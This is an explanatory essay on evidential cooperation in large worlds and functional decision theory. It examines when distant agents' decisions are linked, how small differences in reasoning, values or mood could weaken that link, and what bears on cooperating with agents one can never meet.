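The guard sets FDT's output for an agent who has learned that it is the guard. No arrow leads from this output to FDT's output for the inmate, since a function can give different answers to different inputs. The guard therefore defects, and so does the inmate, which leaves them with 0 and −1 instead of 4 and 3. Adding a common computation on which both outputs depend doesn't help, because setting the guard's output deletes the arrow from that computation to the guard's output. An agent who knew about the game beforehand would prefer a policy of cooperating in either role.

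In reply to the post, a reader pointed to another footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In their preferred version of FDT, agents choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. Such an agent sets a node above both roles and can choose "cooperate as guard, cooperate as inmate". The post's author accepted that this seems to work. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, had already made the same change to deal with a similar problem. The guard and inmate case is therefore a problem for FDT as the equation states it, but not for the version Yudkowsky and Soares favour.

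Choosing policies restores your influence on a copy who has seen something different, but not on someone who chooses policies by a slightly different procedure. Kollin expects asymmetric games to be harder for approximating agents of either kind.

Different values create the same difficulty as different observations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the utility of an outcome is a variable in the agent's model of the world, and that model is one of the inputs. Read literally, the equation gives you no influence on an agent with other values, even if you both follow FDT perfectly. You would still influence exact copies, so the influence ratio would be infinite and ECL would fail. Different evidence, and perhaps a different mood, would block influence in the same way. A supporter of ECL who relies on FDT could treat values as one more role and choose a single policy for agents with all kinds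 of values, as if they didn't yet know which values they would have. They could also define the shared procedure more abstractly, so that it doesn't include values. Either way, influence on agents with other values depends on an extra assumption about what counts as the procedure.

### Whether there is a fact about which procedure a system runs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. His example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the answer and reports its negative, but if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, the two calculators do the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are really only two physical processes,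 and that what they compute depends on how someone interprets them. He believes whether two procedures are similar also depends on interpretation, so functional decision theory can't escape the objection by requiring only similarity.

Theories of computation that do specify which procedure a physical process runs tend to assign it too many, because the process can match different procedures under different mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's decision procedure under some mapping, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its decision.

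MacAskill also objects to the sharp line between predictors and mere correlations. Suppose a process like the smoking lesion correlates with people's choices in Newcomb's problem, and we gradually make it more like someone who predicts them. At some point a tiny physical change will switch FDT's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one. This is odd because the influence itself seems to appear all at once. A sudden switch in the recommendation alone would not be odd, since any theory that compares expected values switches when one option overtakes another.

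Bentham's Bulldog applies the objection to agents that are similar but not identical, such as two brothers or the AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. If each agent's decision procedure is a mathematical function, its output is a mathematical fact. To know whether one agent influences the other, you would have to know how one mathematical fact would differ if another had been false.

### How defenders of FDT reply

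Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though it may be logically impossible, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how others would respond. But they say that working out these dependencies from observation may be the largest open problem for FDT.

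Some philosophers think that FDT doesn't have to consider impossible situations. Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea, although he favours CDT. "My decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm you have in the situation you are imagining, and most people don't know exactly which one they actually have. The impossible supposition arises mainly for agents who are certain of their own algorithm, such as an AI system that can read its source code. Reading the supposition this way makes it coherent but doesn't settle how far influence reaches, because that also depends on whether your twin would be a cooperator if you were one.

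A proof can sometimes show that two agents who differ will still make the same choice. In a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's post, a reader imagines a twin who sits in a blue room while you sit in a red one, and whose program is written in a language where upper and lower case have swapped meanings. If functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates in your situation, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout its reasoning leaves every step valid, so FDT also cooperates in your twin's situation. Translating the program between the two languages doesn't change its behaviour, so your twin cooperates. The argument works because the colours make no difference to the reasoning, and it would not cover a twin who uses a different rule of thumb.

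*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives a more general reply that does not try to define sameness. A pragmatic FDT agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision procedure once inputs and outputs are relabelled. For each candidate, it calculates what it could gain if its choice also set the matching process's output, and weights this by the probability that the match is real. If no candidate beats CDT's recommendation, it follows CDT. The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's answers into the other's, whatever the sign means. The US economy can be ignored until someone finds a match that an agent could use. The post accepts the sudden switch, holding that FDT's recommendation should change at the point where a usable match appears.

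This also partly answers Kollin, since a match doesn't have to cover every situation. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to an insultingly low offer and have nothing else in common. Likewise, two approximations of FDT could differ in countless entries and still match in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent who thinks such a match 60% likely would act on that probability instead of treating the other's choice as fixed. A reader commenting on Kollin's post similarly objects that logical nodes are practical tools for modelling decisions, and that an agent doesn't have to draw a separate one for every small difference in software.

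Pragmatic FDT still requires more than a correlation. It recommends taking both boxes when a predictor bases its prediction on a gene, because nobody can show that the gene would change with the decision. Its suggested tests for a match include trying many inputs to make two processes diverge, and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. You can't run any of these tests on agents you can never contact. You could only argue on general grounds that agents of some kind reason as you do. If that argument failed, pragmatic FDT would reduce to CDT, and you would have no acausal influence on them.

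## How shared reasoning could carry influence to distant agents

You can't test whether an agent you can never contact reasons as you do, so the broad view needs an argument that some distant agents probably do, and that this similarity links their choices to yours. Chi and Aldred admit that the basic case for ECL doesn't show why distant agents would decide in a similar way, how agents with different options can face the same decision, or why the agents you influence would help you rather than somebody else.

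### What two agents need to share

Oesterheld points out that agents with very different values can share a decision theory. Someone who thinks that only close copies make correlated decisions therefore has to explain what else the agents must have in common.

Oesterheld's test is whether a difference changes how either agent thinks about the choice. Different values need not do so. In the donation game, each player wants money in a different bank account, but the argument for cooperating works for every player once you change the account. The same could be true of an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants less suffering, since you can swap one goal for the other throughout the argument and every step remains valid, as with the twin in the blue room.

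Oesterheld's argument shows that different values needn't prevent correlation, but its weak point is that the agents must also estimate probabilities in similar ways. If two agents both follow EDT perfectly, but only one believes that its cooperation is evidence of anyone else's, that agent cooperates and the other defects. Oesterheld concedes that firm conclusions are difficult without an agreed solution to decision theory and to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it.

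Oesterheld notes that if you watched two similar agents make the same decision over and over, you would find no correlation between their choices, because neither agent's choice would ever vary. The correlation exists only for someone who doesn't yet know what the agents' shared reasoning will recommend, and you are in that position when you deliberate.

### Why distant reasoners might converge

One reason Chi and Aldred give for expecting distant agents to reason alike is that, if there is one objectively correct way to reason, reasoners should approach it wherever they live. This is close to Hofstadter's argument from shared rationality.

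Real agents make mistakes, so they converge only to a degree. As in the earlier example of two error-prone agents, better reasoning on both sides would increase influence. But better reasoning would not help ECL if CDT turned out to be correct, because the best reasoners would then converge on defecting.

Even if there is no correct way to reason, some methods work better than others, so successful agents should also come to resemble one another. This seems less helpful to ECL. Agents succeed by predicting accurately and planning well, but cooperating with agents they can never meet brings no observable return, so nothing obviously selects for it. In a comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an FAQ that accompanies the explainer, Chi says that evolution should, as far as she understands it, favour CDT in the limit, although not all humans have ended up following it. Agents could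 therefore come to reason alike in most ways and still differ on whether to cooperate with agents they can never meet.

Evidence from humans gives little support to the idea that intelligent reasoners converge quickly. Professional philosophers have read the same arguments about Newcomb's problem and still disagree about whether to take one box or both, though that may only show that the subject is young.

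Chi and Aldred expect some agents to cooperate with a twin and generalise from there, and some of these to discover something like ECL. Not everyone needs to converge, because even a tiny share could be a great many agents in a large enough universe. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that others dispute this reasoning. In their FAQ, they also raise the possibility that ways of making decisions fall into several clusters, with influence within each cluster but not between them. You might then influence an alien with very different values but not a colleague who shares yours.

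### Whether influence could be negative

Oesterheld finds it implausible that similar reasoning could also make some agents more likely to defect when you cooperate. Suppose you think that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then you learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would naturally raise your estimate slightly, but if that agent were negatively correlated with the others, you would have to lower it. Some eccentric agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld expects evolution to produce few of them.

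Oesterheld argues that an agent gains nothing by deliberately becoming negatively correlated with others so that its own defection would make them cooperate. An agent with no correlation to others can simply defect. An agent that already has a positive correlation should expect similar agents to modify themselves too, which is evidence of more defection. The plan would also require the agent to find out what others do before doing the opposite, and to cooperate whenever they defected.

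Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. For n agents who each either cooperate or defect, Oesterheld shows that the average covariance between pairs can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), though it can be as high as 1/4. The lower limit holds because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative.

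If n agents are all equally likely to cooperate, one agent's cooperation could, on average, reduce the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but could increase it by as many as n − 1. With a million agents, the largest possible increase is 999,999. Oesterheld suggests that someone unsure whether the correlations are positive or negative might therefore act as if positive ones dominate, though he is not certain that this argument works.

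The limit protects ECL less than it seems to, because it covers all agents together, while ECL depends on those with other values. Imagine two equally large groups with different values. Members of the same group always choose alike, and the two groups always choose differently. Each agent's influences then add up to exactly −1, which the limit allows, yet each agent has an influence of −1 on every member of the other group. However, nothing is likely to produce such a world.

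### Different options, the same abstract choice

Agents who reason alike may still have no similar options to choose between. Chi and Aldred imagine that one of them writes an explainer in favour of cooperation while an agent elsewhere changes an AI training run to include more varied views of morality. Each action may benefit the other agent, but it isn't obvious that the two have made the same decision.

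Chi and Aldred answer this by describing the choice more abstractly. In their example, three agents, A, B and C, know that they make decisions in very similar ways. They might be copies of one language model whose prompts differ only in which agent each is told it is. Each can do nothing and keep some money, or act to give a larger sum to one of the others. To give the money, A has to clap her hands, B has to whirr an antenna and C has to stamp a wheel.

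| Agent | Keeps by doing nothing | Can give instead | Receives if everyone gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B | $7 from C |
| B | $1 | $5 to C | $4 from A |
| C | $2 | $7 to A | $5 from B |

A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, so no two of these agents can help each other. A can still think of her choice as one between keeping money and giving it, and she expects the others to think of theirs the same way. C then faces the same choice as A, so if A gives, C probably gives too. A gets $7 if they both give and $1 if they both keep their money. The same reasoning works for much longer circles.

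The example assumes that influence is nearly perfect. If it is weaker, the differences between the agents start to matter. Influence must exceed cost divided by benefit, so A needs an influence of more than 1/7 on C, B needs more than 1/4 on A, and C needs more than 2/5 on B. If each of these influences is 0.3, C should keep its money, since giving costs $2 and brings an expected $1.50. A can work this out, so she has no reason to give, and then B has none either. Nobody gives, even though all three can describe their choice as keeping or giving.

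A different deal could still work if C can give half as much, giving up $1 so that A receives $3.50. With influences of 0.3, the expected benefit of giving is then $1.05 for A, $1.20 for B and $1.50 for C, which is more than the $1 each gives up. Besides describing their choices in the same way, the agents therefore have to settle on how much each should give.

Influence can also run in a circle. In the FAQ, Chi and Aldred consider a case where Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie and Charlie influences Alice. They tentatively answer that Alice should help Charlie. This makes sense if Alice's rule is to help whoever influences her, because Bob is then more likely to follow the same rule and help Alice.

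### Why you can't make an exception for yourself

If you can choose how to describe your decision, you might try to pick a description that favours you. Oesterheld considers a player named Dennis in the donation game, who wants to make it rational for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. If the other 19 players followed this rule, Dennis would collect $43.

The plan fails because his reason for adopting the rule is that he is Dennis, which gives the others no reason to adopt it. A player called Dana who reasons the same way will conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana. If all 20 players make an exception for themselves, each gets $5.

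The reasons behind one agent's choice determine what you can infer from it about another agent's choice. Oesterheld thinks people are often good at making such inferences. Suppose you see Anna bandage her injured right arm with her left hand. If Bob later hurts his left arm, you expect him to bandage it with his right hand, not to copy Anna's movements or bandage Anna. You expect this because you know why Anna bandaged her arm and can work out what the same reason would lead Bob to do.

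In the same way, if you care only about reducing suffering, you can't expect to make distant agents reduce suffering by doing it yourself. You do it to pursue your own values, and a paperclip maximiser acting for that reason would make paperclips. But if you help others because similar reasoners may then help you, a paperclip maximiser acting for that reason would also help others, including you.

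### Who decides which description counts

The main objection is that any act fits many descriptions. You can describe a donation as giving money, as helping a stranger, or as following advice you read this morning, and a different set of agents faces each of those choices. Oesterheld compares this to a problem in Kant's ethics. Kant asks you to act only on a maxim, or principle, that you could want everyone to follow, but nobody seems to know precisely how to identify the maxim behind an act.

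Oesterheld thinks the problem is easier for correlations. There may be no single correct maxim, but any solution to naturalized induction and decision theory would imply how strongly one choice correlates with another. On this view, descriptions only help to estimate a conditional probability, so nobody has to pick the right one. However, Oesterheld expects the solution to depend on an agent's prior probabilities, those it has before seeing evidence. If so, two careful people could still disagree about how much influence they have on the same alien.

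The blog post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* uses two guessing games to show that descriptions can matter even between exact copies. In the first game, you and your copy each choose heads or tails, and you both win a point if the choices match. You are sure to match, so you choose heads and win. In the second, you both win a point only if the choices differ. The best you can do is choose at random and win half the time. If your copy's source of randomness gives the same result as yours, you always lose.

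The second game is the same as the first, except that the names of one player's options are swapped. Classical game theory treats the two games as equivalent, but playing against a copy guarantees a win in one game and is a handicap in the other. The post concludes that superrationality has to treat options differently depending on their names.

In the comments, one reader suggests that players who could see their own numbers might deliberately choose differently, with player 1 taking one option and player 2 the other. The post's author replies that twins with different numbers would then no longer be guaranteed to choose alike in a prisoner's dilemma either. Another reader points out that, in computer science, getting identical programs to agree is a separate problem from getting them to differ.

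For distant agents, something has to determine which of their acts matches yours. Physical sameness does this for an exact copy, but for an alien only the structure of the choice can. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs distinguish the option that helps the other player but leaves you worse off, whatever the options are called. In the guessing games, the payoffs don't distinguish heads from tails, so an alien would be as likely to choose one as the other. The broad view is therefore most plausible where the payoffs alone show which option is cooperative.

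Real choices often lack such a mark. The FAQ describes an agent with three options:

- pay $1 to give you $10
- keep the $1 and give you $1 at no cost
- keep the $1 and give you nothing

You might see the free gift as the least the agent could do, while the agent might see giving nothing as the default. You would then disagree about what counts as cooperating. Chi and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that differences in options are serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. They guess that such differences reduce ECL's value without eliminating it.

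Gloor (2018), in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality), lists many other ways in which agents' situations differ. These include how common their values are, how easily outsiders can promote those values (some are obscure or take many resources to satisfy), how much the agents know about others' values, and how advanced their civilisations are. Any of these differences could affect whether an agent cooperates at all, in which case its situation might no longer be relevantly similar to yours.

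Gloor argues that whether the similarity holds depends on how abstractly the agents view the decision. The actions they should take may vary a great deal, but they could all still be choosing a general rule for cooperating, and each has an incentive to choose the rule that would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it.

A more abstract rule applies to more agents, but you can infer less from it about what they will do for you. Suppose you decide to cooperate mainly with the value systems you know best. As Gloor notes, this makes it more likely that civilisations with completely alien values will also cooperate with the value systems they know best. That may be efficient, but those civilisations probably don't know your values.

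People can also be wrong about which rule they are following, which Gloor calls "superrationalizing". Suppose your values are popular, so you gain if everyone follows the simple policy of supporting whatever benefits the most value systems. You may think your rule is to keep things simple, when you only do so because it suits you. Someone with rare values who reasons the same way will instead insist on special care for rare values, and neither of you will notice that you are doing what Dennis did.

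### One commitment for everyone

In their FAQ, Chi and Aldred propose that agents everywhere could commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents who do ECL with them. Differences in the agents' concrete options would then be unimportant, but only if the commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, they are able to make it, and they are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to do so. Chi and Aldred are optimistic about all three conditions.

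In Finnveden's more exact version, the shared act is using a particular algorithm to make decisions. The algorithm looks for a joint policy that assigns every agent an action. Each agent must expect to do better by following the algorithm than by pursuing only its own values. The policy should also divide the gains fairly, leave no way to make one agent better off without making another worse off, and be one that other agents are likely to find too. The argument for using this algorithm doesn't depend on your particular situation, so Finnveden thinks your decision to use it could plausibly be analogous to a distant agent's.

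One of Finnveden's examples shows how the algorithm deals with unequal options. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can send Alice any sum he likes, and each has an influence of 0.5 on the other. Both benefit if Bob sends between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33 as the natural choice, because it gives each of them an expected gain of about $0.17. That choice relies on both of them measuring their gains in dollars. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants art would also need a way to compare their gains.

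Finnveden also gives a case where the algorithm goes wrong. X and Y can each press a button that costs the presser and Z $1 each and gives the other $3. Z's button costs Z $1 and gives X and Y $1 each. All three can also transfer money to each other. If only X and Y press, each gains $2 and Z loses $2. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, so giving X and Y at least $2 each would leave Z worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Taken literally, the algorithm should find a deal that benefits all three. But X and Y have a good reason to adopt a different rule that leaves Z out, and Finnveden thinks they probably would. So even agents who choose between abstract rules may not choose the same one.

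A commenter on the FAQ doubts that making the commitment achieves what Chi and Aldred want. Intending to help a wide range of values doesn't make your future self do it. Later, you will face a particular opportunity to help others at some sacrifice to your own values. The commenter argues that taking it is evidence about agents in a similar position at that point, not about whether anyone made the original commitment. You could try to bind yourself in advance, for example by spending time among people with different values until you come to share some of them. But this may be much weaker than the full commitment, and the more precisely you specify such a step, the fewer distant agents will face the same decision.

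## How small differences could break the link

The arguments for the broad view assume that agents who accept the same case for cooperating will usually act on it in the same way. Jim Buhler, who studied ECL as a research fellow in 2022, argues that much more has to match for two agents' decisions to be linked. He thinks the conditions are so demanding that you might not meet them even with yourself on another day. He still agrees that, in theory, everyone should take part in ECL, and he is not a critic of superrationality.

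### Buhler's conditions for a link

Buhler's conditions apply to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. For their decisions to be linked, the two players need:

- compatible decision theories, meaning roughly that both theories allow for superrationality or neither does
- belief-forming processes that respond alike, so that similar information leads both players to similar beliefs and neither can alter their own process independently
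- compatible evidence, so that what each player has learned leads them to the same belief about whether they are linked

A shared decision theory is therefore not enough. Like the two EDT agents described earlier, John and Arif in Buhler's example both follow EDT but disagree about whether their decisions are linked. John cooperates if he is confident enough of the link, while Arif defects, and neither has misapplied EDT.

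Something similar happened in an online discussion of ECL. One participant said they would defect against another in a one-shot dilemma, even though both accepted superrationality, because they didn't believe the two of them were correlated. They offered this as proof that shared superrationality is insufficient. It does prove that accepting the same doctrine doesn't guarantee the same choice, but not that influence is zero, since two agents can often choose differently and still have some influence on each other.

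Making the same choice doesn't prove that two agents' decisions are linked. Buhler thinks a CDT agent's decision is linked to a perfect copy's, although the agent ignores the link when choosing. Two unrelated CDT agents will also both defect, but Buhler regards that as a coincidence.

Buhler adds that the players need common knowledge, meaning that each must know that they meet the conditions, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. This seems too strong a condition for the link itself, because exact copies in identical rooms will choose alike whether or not they have checked anything. The players' knowledge affects whether they believe in the link and act on it, but a high enough probability that they meet the conditions is sufficient for that.

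Buhler works out how high in an appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* Let α be the probability Alice assigns to a link between her decision and Bob's, and let Γ be the probability that Bob cooperates if there is no link. The chance that Bob cooperates is then:

- α + Γ(1 − α) if Alice cooperates
- Γ(1 − α) if Alice defects

The difference is α, so Alice's influence on Bob equals her probability of a link. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0. These are the payoffs of the earlier game, in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $3, with $1 added to each payoff. Alice should then cooperate if α is more than 1/3. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the threshold also depends on Γ, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. It becomes (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ),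 which lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

If Alice gave each of Buhler's three conditions a 70% chance and treated them as independent, her probability of a link would be about 0.34, barely enough in the easier game. Buhler thinks she could reasonably estimate how likely Bob is to accept superrationality. He finds it much less clear how she could estimate the chance that Bob forms beliefs as she does, or that he has seen compatible evidence.

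### The same person on another day

Buhler took the argument further in 2023, in a piece he later published with the warnings that it states his views more strongly than he held them and may not reflect what he thinks now. (He credits DiGiovanni with making the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences.)

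Buhler's main example is Alice, an ordinary human whose way of forming beliefs is messy and unstable. When she hears a fact that should change her mind, how far she changes it may depend on her mood and on the speaker's status, appearance, voice and relationship with her. Buhler suspects that such slight differences could have a huge effect on her beliefs and choices. Two versions of Alice who hear the same fact on different days, from different people, may therefore reach beliefs that are not linked, although they share nearly all their history. Strangers would have even less chance of a link, and Buhler argues that the links that exist mostly come from a common origin.

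Careful people can plausibly reach different beliefs from the same evidence. *Could've Thought Otherwise* compares evaluating evidence to polling an electorate, where even the best pollsters get slightly different results. But a slight difference in belief changes a choice only when the belief is close to the threshold for cooperating. Suppose Alice cooperates when her probability of a link is above 1/3. If that probability is 0.6 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, she cooperates on both days. If it is 0.35 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, she cooperates only on Monday. Buhler's example works only if the decision is close or small differences grow as Alice reasons.

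Buhler also describes how he would decide for himself. On a day when he felt ambitious, he would go through these steps:

1. He is confident in a non-causal decision theory, so he might have influence over the other player.
2. He starts by assuming that their decisions are almost certainly not linked.
3. He works out the conditions for a link and looks for reasons to revise that assumption.
4. If he finds any, he raises his probability of a link.
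5. He calculates from this probability and the payoffs whether to cooperate.

On a less ambitious day, he would decide after step 2 that looking for such unlikely reasons isn't worth the time, and defect. Even on two ambitious days, he could reach different decisions. Conversations with Kollin shaped the conditions he uses in step 3, so without those conversations he might have approached the problem differently. He has no precise rule for step 4, so his mood could affect how far he revises his probability.

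In this example, the ambitious Buhler has no influence over the less ambitious one, who defects without doing the work, partly because Buhler assumes by default that there is no link. Someone who assumed a link by default with people who reason this way would cooperate on lazy days, and might still cooperate after thinking harder. Cooperation is most fragile for people who think it needs a special justification each time. Buhler thinks everyone should share his default until they find solid evidence against it, but this is part of what the two camps dispute.

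### Whether it matters how beliefs arose

In a comment on Buhler's conditions, Oesterheld asked why belief-forming processes should matter at all. Suppose Alice and Bob have completely different processes and evidence but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share all their beliefs and their way of deciding. If that way of deciding is EDT or FDT, they will both cooperate, and Oesterheld thinks they should. He granted that, in practice, agents will typically need similar processes and evidence to arrive at the right beliefs.

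Buhler replied with an example in which Bob cooperates no matter what. Alice may be convinced that her decision and Bob's are linked, in which case she should cooperate. But her belief is false, because if she defected, Bob would still cooperate and she would get more. Two agents can both believe in a link that doesn't exist. The test is whether both would have defected if one of them had concluded that they should. Buhler thinks the answer depends on how they came to their beliefs.

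Oesterheld's case shows that two agents' decisions can be linked even if the agents don't form their beliefs in similar ways. In that case, Alice and Bob apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, so it doesn't matter how each of them came to hold those beliefs. Buhler's Bob is not a counterexample, because he doesn't use Alice's procedure.

Buhler's reply does show that Alice can be confident of a link that doesn't exist. Finnveden defines influence by the agent's own probabilities, so by that measure Alice could have a lot of influence over Bob and still lose by acting on it. She needs evidence that Bob shares her beliefs and her way of deciding. If Bob is a distant stranger, she can't observe his beliefs, so she would have to argue that he probably forms them as she does, from similar evidence.

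The two positions also differ over where forming beliefs ends and deciding begins. If Alice already has all her beliefs and only has to apply EDT, only that step has to match Bob's. But if she is still working out whether they are linked, her belief-forming process is part of how she decides. A new thought that leads her to defect might never occur to Bob if he thinks quite differently. Oesterheld accepted that Alice must not be able to change her beliefs in a way that makes her defect without making Bob much more likely to defect too. He counted this as a requirement on how the agents decide, not on how they form beliefs.

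Buhler came to think that he and Oesterheld mostly agreed but were using incompatible definitions. He still worried that Oesterheld's wording makes the link seem more robust than it is. It is easy to argue that very different agents could converge on the same decision theory, but much harder to argue that they would also converge on every detail that determines whether one can defect without the other defecting too.

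### Whether influence drops sharply or gradually

For simplicity, Buhler assumes that two agents' decisions are either completely linked or not linked at all. Influence can still take any value from 0 to 1, because it equals Alice's probability that the link exists. Buhler points out that being unsure about a complete link is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one.

Treutlein made a similar suggestion in reply to a commenter who wanted a measure of similarity on which nearly identical algorithms could cooperate almost as well as identical ones. Two fully specified algorithms in fully specified situations are either logically identical or not, but he suggested that correlations vary smoothly because we are unsure about the other agent's algorithm and situation. He could also imagine this approach implying that humans never correlate with anything, so correlation may still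 fall steeply as agents become less similar.

How steeply influence falls depends on how many judgments have to match. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Buhler. Suppose a decision rests on k judgments, and each of yours matches the other agent's with probability q, independently of the rest. If all k match, you both choose the same way; otherwise, your choices are independent. Your influence is then the probability that all k match, which is q^k. With q = 0.9, this is 0.35 for 10 judgments and about 0.005 for 50. If cooperating requires an influence of more than 1/3, it is worthwhile with 10 judgments but not with 11.

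Now suppose that no single judgment is essential because the majority decides. Each judgment is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting, and any judgment of the other agent's that doesn't match yours is an independent coin toss. Many of these mismatches leave the majority unchanged. With q = 0.9, influence is 0.83 for 5 judgments and stays above 0.71 for any larger odd number. As the number of judgments grows, influence approaches (2/π) × arcsin(q).

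| Judgments behind the decision | Influence if q = 0.5 | Influence if q = 0.9 | Influence if q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5, all of which must match | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10, all of which must match | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50, all of which must match | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| Very many, with the majority deciding | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The fragile view is right if decisions are like the middle rows of the table, and much less convincing if they are like the last one. (The earlier calculation with agents who sometimes depart from an ideal theory had only one step at which each could go wrong, so influence declined gently.)

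The middle rows also assume that mismatches are independent, which is doubtful for moods because a bad mood can affect many judgments at once. Suppose a bad mood makes two versions of Alice disagree 10% of the time, and they otherwise agree on everything. All 50 judgments then match 90% of the time, so her influence is 0.9, compared with 0.005 if each judgment had an independent 10% chance of differing.

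In Buhler's own procedure, by contrast, giving up at any step leads him to defect. Suppose two agents must each pass 10 such steps before cooperating. Each passes any given step 90% of the time, and their results match with q = 0.9 as before. If you cooperate, you must have passed every step, which makes it about 90% likely that the other agent has too. If you defect, the other agent's chance of cooperating is only about 5%. Your influence is therefore 0.85, much more than the 0.35 in the table. With 50 steps, each agent cooperates only about 0.5% of the time but your influence is still 0.6, so a long chain of reasoning can make cooperation rare without making influence weak.

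### How consistent people are

Nobody seems to have counted the judgments behind a decision to cooperate with distant strangers, but studies in which people answer the same question twice give a rough idea of q. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners judged some writing samples twice, producing 620 pairs of conclusions. The two conclusions matched exactly in 68% of pairs, were within one category of each other in 92%, and were complete reversals in only 1%.

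These figures could support either view. If 10 such judgments all had to match exactly, influence would be 0.68^10, or about 0.02. If only a complete reversal broke the link, influence would be 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Most of the inconsistency was in how strongly the examiners stated their conclusions. Alice's moods may likewise change her confidence much more often than her conclusion.

Moral judgments seem to behave in a similar way. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* looked at sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others. People's overall pattern of judgments was quite stable over short periods, though they changed some individual ratings, plausibly because distorting influences on single cases average out over many. This supports the gentler decline for decisions that weigh many considerations, but not for decisions that depend on every one.

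People are also fairly consistent about cooperating. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found that cooperative behaviour was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* gives figures for people who played prisoner's dilemmas in two studies, one with a single stake and the other with several games at different stakes. The table shows how often two groups cooperated in the study with several stakes.

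| Stake | Cooperated fully in the single-stake study | Never cooperated in the single-stake study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.0% | 71.5% | 18.5 points |
| Medium | 90.0% | 49.0% | 41.0 points |
| High | 82.5% | 24.5% | 58.0 points |

If each participant's other self were a separate player, and you knew nothing else about them, the high-stakes figures would correspond to an influence of 0.58. That is well above 1/3, but it overstates the connection because it leaves out everyone who cooperated only partly in the single-stake study. It is also weak evidence about links between reasoners. The consistency may come from a stable willingness to cooperate, and someone who already knows how cooperative they are would learn less from making one more choice.

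The low-stakes figures support Buhler's argument more strongly. With the same people and the same form of game, the difference falls to 18.5 points, because most people cooperate when they give up little by doing so. So a change in the situation can make one choice weaker evidence about another, even when the people stay the same.

Experiments on mood are inconclusive. Kjell and Thompson (2013), in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, had 95 people write essays designed to induce guilt, joy or no strong emotion before playing a repeated dilemma. The emotions had no significant main effect on cooperation, but the players' existing tendency to cooperate had one. Nguyen and Noussair (2022), in *Incidental Emotions and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, used virtual reality videos to induce fear, happiness or disgust. All three groups cooperated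 less than a neutral group in a game about contributing to a common fund. Mood can evidently matter, but lower average cooperation doesn't show how often mood would change a particular person's decision, or that its effects are as large and unpredictable as Buhler suspects.

Agents who want their decisions to be linked could try to base them on fewer judgments. In the online discussion of ECL, the other participant argued that anyone interested in distant gains from trade should be a very simple and clear superrational cooperator, because making clever exceptions would lose more than it gained. A simple rule leaves less room for moods and differences of interpretation. But if an agent adopts the rule only after calculating that it is beneficial, its decision still depends on every judgment in that calculation.

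## Whether agents who decide alike also value alike

Even if small differences between agents don't break the link between their decisions, ECL could still fail, because you might influence agents who share your values much more than you influence everyone else. If your influence is 0.9 on agents with your values and 0.1 on the rest, you still readily influence the rest, but the ratio is 9, about three times the threshold in the million-agent model.

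The ratio depends on why agents decide alike. It should be close to 1 if the causes are unrelated to values, but it could be much higher if they also shape what agents want.

### The argument from common origin

Jim Buhler argues for a shared cause in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, the 2023 piece that also contains the example of Alice's moods. Alice wants to spend her career reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. She then learns about ECL and wonders whether to work instead towards a compromise between her own values and those of the agents whose decisions are linked to hers. Buhler thinks this should change her plans only if:

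- a fair number of the linked agents have values different from hers
- she can find out what those values are and how common each one is, or at least find some useful rules of thumb for cooperating
- she knows of actions that would serve the compromise better than pursuing her own goals would

Buhler's criticism is about the need to know the linked agents' values. He says he hasn't thought carefully enough about the other two conditions to judge whether Alice meets them.

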